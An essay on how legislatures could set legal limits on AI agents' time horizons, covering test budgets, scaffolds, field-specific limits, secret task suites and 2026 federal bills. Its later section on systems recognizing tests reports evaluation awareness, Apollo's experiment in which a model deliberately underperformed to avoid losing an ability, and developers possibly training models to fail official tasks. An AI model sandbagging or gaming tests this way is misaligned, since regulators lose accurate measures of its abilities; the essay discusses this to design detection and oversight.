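METR averages an agent's six runs on a task, so a single lucky success gives a success rate of one in six. A tester who counted the task as solved if any run succeeded would get a longer horizon, because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, as in the retry formula.

Agents can also submit several answers within one run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999, and told the model either whether each answer was correct or only that the software had saved it. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks where they studied it. Knowing whether an answer was right helped most on difficult academic questions and on software repairs, where it could guide further search.

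The law's purpose should determine whether the tester tells the agent when it has succeeded. Hackers can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so an agent should get that information in a test of hacking ability. An agent that writes a market report overnight gets no such signal, so it shouldn't get one in a test of unattended office work.

### Scaffold

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much work into the scaffolds they sell to programmers, so METR's simpler ones might understate what the models can do. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them before the agent takes the best one.

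METR then randomly resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The commercial scaffolds are designed for use with a user present. In Codex, GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a statute that named one scaffold would favor some developers' models. A fairer rule would have the tester try several scaffolds on the development set and use the one that gives the longest horizon.

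Software faults can also look like failures by the agent. METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR staff had to rescore them. Wang and colleagues found a worse case in a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

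A regulator that counted such runs as failures could clear a system that should be above the legal threshold. The statute should require testers to repeat those runs and should specify whether the provider's filters stay on during testing. A filter that blocks a hacking task shortens the measured horizon, but the model can do the task again if someone removes the filter.

### Several agents

A rule that tested only "one agent" would be hard to apply because Triframe uses several copies of the model for every action, and Claude Code can start extra agents to search files or make plans. If a statute capped the tokens each agent could use, a company running ten agents could use ten times as many, so the cap should cover all tokens used on the task.

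How much a team adds depends on the work. McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long run with dividing them among several shorter runs. Dividing them helped most on questions that need no tools and least on tasks in which the agent changes a computer system step by step. Most of METR's longer tasks are of this last kind, and METR excludes work that people could easily divide, so separate attempts would probably do little to lengthen a time horizon measured on its tasks.

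Unlike agents making separate attempts, cooperating agents can share what they learn, but they can also mislead each other. In 11 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault was in coordination between agents. A legislature worried about teams of agents would have to test such teams on projects large enough to divide among their members.

### Effort

Elicitation is testers' term for getting the best performance out of a model, which includes choosing the scaffold, writing instructions and fixing spurious failures. A regulator short of time might do very little of it. The METR researcher who compared scaffolds thought that minor changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could make Claude Code and Codex moderately better. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple methods for every model and describe their results as a lower bound.

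A statute could set a minimum elicitation effort, such as using the model's highest reasoning setting, spending a stated number of staff days on the development set, and keeping a written record of what the staff tried. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments that could be a starting point. Thousands of customers will try more after release than any minimum requires, so the law should also say whether a much better public scaffold triggers a new test.

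### What long tasks cost

The right budget depends partly on whether longer tasks are more expensive per hour of human work. Ord estimated this from METR's chart for GPT-5 by dividing the budget an agent needed to reach a given horizon by that horizon's length. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour for 45-minute tasks and about $120 for two-hour tasks, roughly what a software engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Ord concluded that the evidence for hourly costs rising exponentially was moderate. If they do, the longest horizons will first be reached at impractical prices.

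Ord's method probably overstates these costs. An agent's horizon rises partly because it passes some tasks much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to cover those too, so dividing it by the horizon makes a typical task look more expensive than it is. Ord also warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and may have been several times too high. AISI's measurements suggest the opposite trend. If the tokens needed grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with each doubling of task length, tokens per human hour stay level or fall. But the measurements cover only the cheapest successes, and newer models can cost more per token, so neither analysis settles the question.

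Agents can also spend money on things other than tokens. METR's July note proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors' accounts suggested that each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. Above those budgets, a person would achieve more for the same money. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work.

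In most of those runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so a cap on tokens alone would have left most of the spending uncapped. METR's July comparison of scoring methods advises counting every cost, including experiments.

### Writing a budget into law

A legislature could set the budget as a fixed number of tokens. Every tester would apply the same limit, and it would be easy to check. But the number would go out of date as prices fall and customers can afford more. The amount of work a model does per token also varies. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tests, at 2.5 times the price per token. On those tests, a cap written for the older model would have let the newer one do about three times as much work. A fixed number of tokens works better for comparing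 models tested in the same month than as a limit meant to last for years.

Another choice is to let the agent spend up to what a person would earn for the same task. If a task takes a skilled person eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent may spend up to $800. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $800 buys 16 million tokens of output, 80 million of new input or 800 million of input that the model has recently processed. It would also pay for about 80 runs at AISI's average cost per run.

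The $800 cap should cover failed attempts and the time someone spends checking. If each attempt costs $200 and succeeds one time in four, a success costs $800 on average, the same as paying the person. If someone also needs half an hour to check each attempt, at the same wage, each attempt costs $250 and a success costs $1,000 on average. The cap then covers three attempts, with at most a 58% chance that one succeeds. The agent would pass this task under a 50% standard and fail it under an 80% one.

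This cap suits a rule about economic use, such as one meant to apply when companies can replace employees. It grows with the task, so it doesn't cut off long tasks the way a fixed budget does, unless token needs grow as steeply as in AISI's illustration. It also stays meaningful as prices change. A price cut could push an existing product over the threshold, which is reasonable because a cheaper agent is more likely to replace someone. The law would have to specify the wage. It should also use the lowest price at which anyone can buy the service, because otherwise a developer could shorten its horizon by charging the regulator more.

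A rule about worst cases needs a different budget, because someone trying to break into a bank may spend far more than a programmer's wage. The rule could require the tester to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, but that may never happen. AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate on its cyber tasks. METR's July comparison cites figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

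The law therefore needs a rule for when to stop raising the budget. Ord treats a model as saturated when a 10% increase in cost adds only 1% to its horizon, so doubling the budget adds about 7%. Ord admits the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a tester could apply it. By this rule, METR could probably have stopped with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where quadrupling the budget barely changed the horizon. AISI could not have stopped at 50 million tokens, because its estimate for the strongest models had been growing by more than 50% with each doubling of the budget. A dollar ceiling, set at what a well-funded attacker might spend, would limit the cost of testing a model that never saturates.

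One set of expensive runs could serve both kinds of rule. The tester would run each task at the worst-case budget, then calculate the horizon at the human wage by counting any run that cost more than that wage as a failure. The horizon at the human wage would be somewhat too low, because an agent that expects to spend $10,000 may work less economically than one that knows it has $800. If this horizon came out just under the limit, the tester would have to run the agent again at the smaller budget.

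## One number for all work or one for each field

An AI agent that can repair a shop's order form may still fail at a job the owner finds easier, such as clicking through an accounting program to enter last week's orders. Its time horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence of how long an accounting job it could finish, so a legislature that wants a limit in hours must decide whether one number should cover all work.

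### How far horizons differ

In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks from different kinds of work, in a follow-up study for METR. Horizons grew exponentially, with a median doubling time of about four months, but the doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites the study as finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times longer for software or reasoning tasks than for computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. If that gap applied to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour software horizon, its computer-use horizon would be between 7 and 18 minutes.

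A legislature couldn't fix such gaps with a conversion table, because the table would go out of date. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by about 60%. In some fields, a task's length hardly predicts its difficulty. A horizon in hours of video would mean very little, for example, because the length of a long video makes little difference to how well an AI system answers questions about it. This may be because many questions depend on a single scene.

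Cybersecurity has the best data outside software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses timed expert attempts for more than a third of its hacking tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It measures horizons at 80% success with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI calculates from METR's data that 80% horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months, so horizons in the two fields seem to have been growing at similar rates.

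AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The suite could not have shown whether a model exceeded a legal limit of 20 hours for hacking.

Other cyber estimates differ on how long the horizon is. Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, doubling roughly every five months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 came out about seven months after Peters's note, and at the growth rate Peters found, the horizon would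 have reached only about 16 minutes by then. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks, the human completion times and the token budgets, which suggests that a cyber limit would depend on its task suite as much as a software limit does.

Biology barely has the tests needed to set a separate limit. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, describes earlier biology benchmarks as mostly short and made up of factual questions or isolated analyses. One of the more complex, CompBioBench, has 100 problems that AI models finished in 11 to 18 minutes on average. Software engineering already has SWE-Marathon, a benchmark whose tasks would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

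### Jobs where length hardly matters

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary office work, where the time-horizon method runs into a different problem. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do in each occupation, limited to those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. A pool of 41 language models attempted 12,078 examples of these tasks. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

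The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the answers, and task length made little difference. In METR's 2025 data, the log-odds of success fall by 1.08 when a task becomes ten times as long. In the survey they fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% chance of acceptance to about 53%.

Such a flat curve makes horizons nearly useless as a legal measure. On the survey's pooled curve, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is under three seconds. Both figures are at or beyond the edges of the data, but the same models would exceed any limit between them at a 50% success rate and fall below it at 80%. Horizons also seem to distort growth. The horizon at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or more than fortyfold between spring 2024 and summer 2025, while the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer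 to measure progress by success rates.

Mertens and colleagues also tested several explanations for the flat curve. Removing METR's shortest tasks reduced the slope of METR's curve only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates could explain the whole difference only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks usually have a definite right result and office work often doesn't. The survey's format may also have contributed. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and each answer had to fit in 700 words. A person who spends a week on a report may spend most of it finding files and questioning colleagues, which the survey left out.

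The slope also varied by occupation. It was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.39, and in about half of the job families the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. In legal work, models succeeded 49.8% of the time with no clear change as tasks got longer, so there was no length at which success fell to 50%. For work like this, a law would do better to define its threshold as a success rate on a named set of tasks.

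### The case for one limit and for several

A single limit is easy to explain and to compare from year to year. A developer can't escape it by arguing that its product belongs to another field, and a regulator has only one suite to maintain. AI systems that do well in one field also tend to do well in others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.68 between benchmarks from the same category. But these correlations rest on few observations, and newer models trained with more computing power tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so a strong correlation across several years doesn't mean that two models released in the same month will rank the same way in every field.

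There is some evidence that a model's abilities in different fields don't always advance together. Besides general capability, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller, borderline-significant pattern in which some models do well on tasks they carry out as agents but poorly on vision and mathematics. A model can also jump ahead in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's advance was clearest in writing programs that exploit known weaknesses. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses, so even "cybersecurity" may be too broad for one number.

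A limit based on software tasks could miss a system that is dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and could burden a coding tool that poses little danger in either field. How much each mistake matters depends on which dangers the law is meant to prevent.

### Two systems that swap places

Suppose a regulator tests two invented products, a programming assistant called Mason and an agent called Picklock that companies use to test their own security.

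| Field | Mason's 50% horizon | Picklock's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 hours | 12 hours |
| Cybersecurity | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Biology | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Mason needs a license under a 40-hour limit on software tasks but not under an eight-hour limit on cybersecurity tasks. The reverse is true for Picklock.

If a law averages each model's time horizons across fields, the ranking of models depends on the kind of average and the weights. The ordinary average is 21 hours for Mason and just under 10 for Picklock, but the geometric mean, which METR uses for human times, is 4.9 hours for Mason and 5.8 for Picklock. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. That is reasonable for a buyer's guide, but a legislature would have to defend its weights to every developer they harmed. Averages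 are also easy to manipulate. If Picklock's developer trained away its biology skills until that horizon fell to three minutes, Picklock's geometric mean would drop to about two hours, but it would still be as good at hacking as before.

Using the highest horizon in any field prevents that trick, because weakness in one field can't hide strength in another. But Mason's highest horizon is 60 hours and Picklock's is 16, so a 40-hour limit would again cover only Mason. Horizons tend to be longest in software, so the rule would usually amount to a limit on software horizons. A legislature could lower the limit to 15 hours to include Picklock, but it would then cover every coding tool with a horizon of a work week.

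**Setting a limit for each field.** Suppose the limits are 100 hours for software, eight for cybersecurity and four for biology, and crossing any one of them triggers the law. Picklock is over the cybersecurity limit, and Mason is under all three. This works like dividing each horizon by its field's limit and then applying the highest-field rule. Picklock's highest ratio is 2, and Mason's is 0.6.

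Separate limits cost more because each field needs its own tasks and its own experts to time. Each added limit also makes it more likely that measurement error will put a system on the wrong side of one. A legislature would have to decide where one field ends and another begins, even though they overlap in existing tests, as METR's software suite already contains cybersecurity tasks. Any field missing from the list would have no limit. With the tests available in 2026, a law could plausibly set a high limit for software and a lower one for cybersecurity, but a biology limit would have to wait for suites with enough long tasks.

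### Scales without equal steps

The two averages give conflicting results for Mason and Picklock because they treat different increases as equal. The ordinary average counts an increase from 59 to 60 hours the same as an increase from 1 hour to 2, while the geometric mean counts every doubling the same. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody knows which increases are equal, for time horizons or for any other measure of AI capability.

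A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. A student who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it would be absurd to call the student 50% better. Lewis points out that ranking abilities requires only a loose link between the test and the ability, while comparing their sizes requires an almost exact one. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the 50% horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If horizons measured capability in equal steps, that version change would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

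Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need to complete tasks rises exponentially as the tasks get harder for them. On METR's suite, every additional 6% of tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, so steady improvement in the score looks like exponential growth in hours. Lewis raises a similar objection to measures of how well a model predicts text, which are the basis of perplexity.

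The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to estimate benchmark horizons, does without human time. Epoch AI fits the benchmark scores with the same kind of logistic curve as METR:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A regulator could extend this scale with harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, without paying people to do timed tasks.

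Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that these equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve. A clipped straight line fits the benchmark scores almost exactly as well but would space the models differently.

A law with one limit in one field doesn't need a scale with equal steps. A limit of 40 hours is also a limit of 2,400 minutes, or of 11.2 doublings from one minute, and the same systems exceed it whichever unit is used. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't count against a simple cut-off, but it does count against rules that depend on distances between scores, including any rule that averages fields or restricts a system for being "twice as capable" as another. It also means a legislator can't assume that a system at half the limit is half as dangerous.

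A cut-off needs a reliable ranking of models, and the ranking is only roughly stable. *Messier* (2026) rebuilt a capability ranking from a separate collection of benchmark results and compared it with Epoch AI's for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84, and about the same for programming and mathematics. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one pair of models in six is ordered differently in the two rankings. Most of those pairs probably have similar scores, so the disagreements would matter most for systems near the limit.

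Using the ECI in a statute would bring its own problems. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a model's score can shift slightly when others enter the data. The units can change too. Lewis notes that the index originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. A statute would have to freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, or name a reference model instead of a number. Some of the underlying benchmark scores come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering scores, but a developer that wanted to stay under a legal limit would have an incentive to choose low ones.

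Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. Picklock is such a model. *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cyber version. A legal limit based on the general index would therefore have barely reflected hacking ability. The separate versions can show that a model is unusually strong in one field, but Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so a regulator couldn't use them to tell whether hacking is advancing faster than coding.

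*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models, then splits the scale into four kinds of skill because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. A legislature would face the same problem if it used any single index to compare AI systems with workers. A horizon in hours avoids part of this problem because it compares agents and people on the same tasks, but the comparison holds only within the field those tasks come from.

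## Who sets the test tasks and runs the test

Nguyen and Fithian mention that the *New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". Because its role is informal, METR can choose which models to measure. It gives priority to evaluations that help to assess the risks of autonomy, and measures some other models for research or out of curiosity. It asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. AISI's hacking tests had put GPT-5.5 well above the trend, so a legislature would particularly have wanted a figure for it.

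That is reasonable for a nonprofit with limited capacity. A law that restricted systems above a certain horizon would need a tester that is required to measure every system the law covers and has the staff to do so on time. It would also need tasks that developers have not seen and a way for developers to challenge the result.

### The workload

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory be finished in about a day. It takes longer because the software that launches the runs breaks, some tasks need fixing, and staff have to review suspicious runs. An unreleased model takes extra work because METR has to control access to it and debug an unfamiliar interface.

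A government could manage this testing. If ten developers each released a new model or a major upgrade every two months, there would be 60 evaluations a year. That is at least 60 to 120 weeks of work for a team like METR's, so about three teams could probably keep up. Separate limits for software and cybersecurity would roughly double the work.

Developers would probably mind the delay more than the cost. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, so it can take its time. If a law required a result before release, developers would have to wait a week or two to release each finished model, and perhaps each upgrade. How often they waited would depend largely on how the law defined an upgrade. It could borrow a definition from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. The bill defines a "substantial modification"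 as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

### The cost of long tasks

Running the test costs less than making it. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so the cost per task is closer to $32,000. A suite of 30 such tasks would cost $960,000 and take 19,200 hours, nearly ten years of full-time work, compared with 2,529 hours for METR's whole first suite. If only half of the attempts succeeded, the regulator would have to pay for about eight attempts per task to get four usable times.

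A government could fund these tests, but finding people to do the tasks is harder. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, an early draft of the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Lee doubts that METR could recruit experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Each timed attempt would also take at least four weeks, after someone had written and debugged the task.

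A regulator could instead ask experts how long a task would take, as METR does for about 29% of its tasks and most of its longest ones. But a developer whose product was illegal under a 40-hour limit could then object that the task lengths were only estimates.

A regulator enforcing a single limit could save money by timing people mainly on tasks near that limit. METR, by contrast, needs reliable times along the whole scale because it wants to track progress from seconds to weeks. If the limit were 40 hours, the regulator could pay for careful timing of tasks between about 20 and 80 hours and check directly how often a system completes them.

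### Secret tasks

Developers who had seen a task could prepare their models for it. Researchers usually worry that public solutions, like those Witkin found for some of METR's first tasks, make a model's measured horizon too long. The 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* added that developers know the topics of METR's tasks. Developers can therefore train on similar problems, perhaps without intending to influence the result.

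A legal limit would reverse the incentive. A developer near the limit would want its model to have a short horizon, so it might train the model to fail the known tasks, or tasks like them, while keeping its abilities on other tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. A developer that recognized one long task could therefore shorten its model's measured horizon by several hours.

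Commercial pressure would discourage this kind of cheating, because companies also want to advertise capable models. A developer that told customers its agent could work for a week, but told the regulator ten hours, would invite an investigation. But it could avoid the contradiction by training the model to fail only on tasks that resemble the official ones.

Using a task also puts its secrecy at risk. To test a commercial model, the tester usually sends the task to the developer's own computers, so the company being tested can see it. METR faces a similar problem with openly available models, and uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep its data. A regulator could demand the same of developers and inspect their logs, or it could run a copy of the model on its own machines. Running its own copy would protect the tasks better but make the model easier to steal, because it would be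 stored in one more place.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would give evaluators access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. If that access included training data, an evaluator could search it for copies of the test tasks. The search would find exact copies more easily than practice problems written in the same style.

A regulator also needs enough secret tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in METR's January suite, but these belong to only 79 families of related tasks. Someone who learned one task in a family would have a good idea of the others, so a regulator with 228 tasks may have far fewer independent secrets. It would also need spare families to replace leaked tasks and retest developers that appeal.

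### Published rules and appeals

Everything except the tasks can be public. Before testing begins, a regulator could publish the formula, the family weights, the pass marks, the token budget and the rules for choosing a scaffold. METR already publishes its analysis code and raw results while keeping many of its tasks private. The published code and results allowed outsiders such as Nguyen, Fithian and ErnestScribbler to check its calculations.

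The regulator could also publish tasks as it retires them, so developers could see whether past tests were fair. It would then have to pay for replacements. Replacing ten of the 30 tasks in the example every year would cost about $320,000 annually for timing alone, and each change to the suite could change the measured horizons.

A developer that received an adverse result would need some way to appeal it without seeing the tasks. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders offer a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, a developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington, D.C., and to the appeals court above it.

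These courts would be well placed to decide whether the regulator followed its published rules, but would find it harder to judge whether a particular task was fair. A court could appoint an independent expert to examine disputed tasks in confidence, or order a new test using the spare families. Retests would need a limit, since each one would expose more tasks and give the developer another chance at a lucky result.

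### When a system recognizes the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The laboratory test followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The software recognized the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

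Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the cheating, because the cars passed it every time. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

AI systems are getting better at telling when someone is testing them. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a system behaves as it should, while time-horizon tests measure what it can do, so this result does not imply that the model would hide its abilities. However, the tasks used to measure time horizons are probably easy to recognize as tests, because they have complete instructions and are scored automatically.

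There is older evidence that a system can underperform on purpose when a high score has consequences. In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally answered almost every question correctly, but after reading these documents it got only about a third right. A legal limit on horizons would create a similar situation, since a score above the limit could lead to a ban. The experiment can't show how often models would underperform under such a law, because Apollo made the consequence unusually obvious and current models differ greatly from those of 2024.

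Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI system might learn during training to underperform on tests without anyone intending it. A statute could punish developers that conceal their models' abilities, but it would miss these accidental cases if it required proof of intent. The law might therefore make the developer responsible for any inaccurate result, whatever the cause, because the developer knows the most about the model's training.

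A tester could run the equivalent of a road test by comparing the official horizon with the system's record in ordinary use, including the developer's own logs. Agents normally do much worse on their companies' internal jobs than on METR's tasks, so a system that did as well or better at work would look suspicious. The comparison would catch only gross underperformance on the test, because the normal gap is so large that a developer could halve a system's measured horizon and the results would still look ordinary.

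The tester could also train the system further on solved examples of similar tasks. If its score rose far more than is usual after such training, the system had probably been hiding some of its ability.

### Three possible testers

A government laboratory could build the suite and test every system itself. AISI already does much of this work in the UK, and CAISI would be the natural choice in the United States. Such a laboratory doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can keep one secret suite for all of them. Its main weaknesses are staffing and politics. One critic's post about the July bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That office would write the rules for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. It would need more staff and expertise to test every system as well.

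Companies may also fear that officials would use the test against them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sees this fear in a draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and describes the company as a target of a "capricious executive branch". The fear seems a good reason to publish the rules and let companies appeal to a court. It is a weaker argument against government testing, because an unfair official could also pressure a private evaluator that needed a license.

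Another option is to license private evaluators. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports this, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and the science has to develop quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing avoids writing detailed technical standards into law and uses the industry's own specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more cautious, warning in comments on a federal framework OpenAI proposed that required evaluations and outside audits depend on methods nobody has developed yet.

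If competing evaluators each used their own tasks, the same model could have several time horizons, and its developer could hire whichever evaluator gave the shortest. Even METR's first two task suites gave GPT-5 horizons more than an hour apart. A law that sets a single limit therefore needs a single task suite. Private evaluators could still run the tests, as long as the regulator owned the tasks and assigned evaluators to developers.

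The third option is to let developers test their own systems and have someone check. Developers can test fastest, and they know best how to get good results from their own models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Illinois went further and required independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

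Self-testing suits a transparency law better than it suits a horizon limit. An auditor who reads a developer's records can confirm that it ran the tests, but would have trouble detecting that it made little effort to get good results. Carmakers also run most of their own official emissions tests in the United States, and the government repeats only some of them. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups including Consumer Reports urged the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government set the standards.

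### What the 2026 bills would create

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 is law, but each would give the Commerce Department a role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act in November, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are drafting the SAFE AI Act. The table adds Anthropic's draft, which *Politico* published in October.

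| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators with a federal license | The Commerce Department, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
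| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The July text of FRONTIER describes the licensing system in most detail. The system would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire an evaluator that had proved it was independent of the industry. The evaluator would propose its own benchmarks and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, and report at least every six months. It could lose its license if its methods became obsolete, and a saturated test suite might well count as obsolete. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings, and a horizon test would need this kind of check.

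Because evaluators choose their own benchmarks, the bill could produce several horizons for each model. The department could address this by requiring a common benchmark suite, since the July text lets it set minimum requirements for assessments.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as this did not compromise their independence. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. As Hashim points out, the draft has no licensing and does not let the department set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicts that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

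Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose and hire their evaluators, so they could prefer lenient ones. But under its July text, an evaluator would lose its license if the models it approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft doesn't license evaluators, so it has no such penalty. It would also suit a horizon limit poorly, because a judge could face two horizons from two task suites, with no official rule for choosing between them.

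Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing system, in which no advanced model could be released without approval. A horizon test would fit into the approval process. The Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 expressly avoided authorizing mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the government's later actions amounted to licensing. Hashim and colleagues similarly think MONITOR would formalize the administration's current approach.

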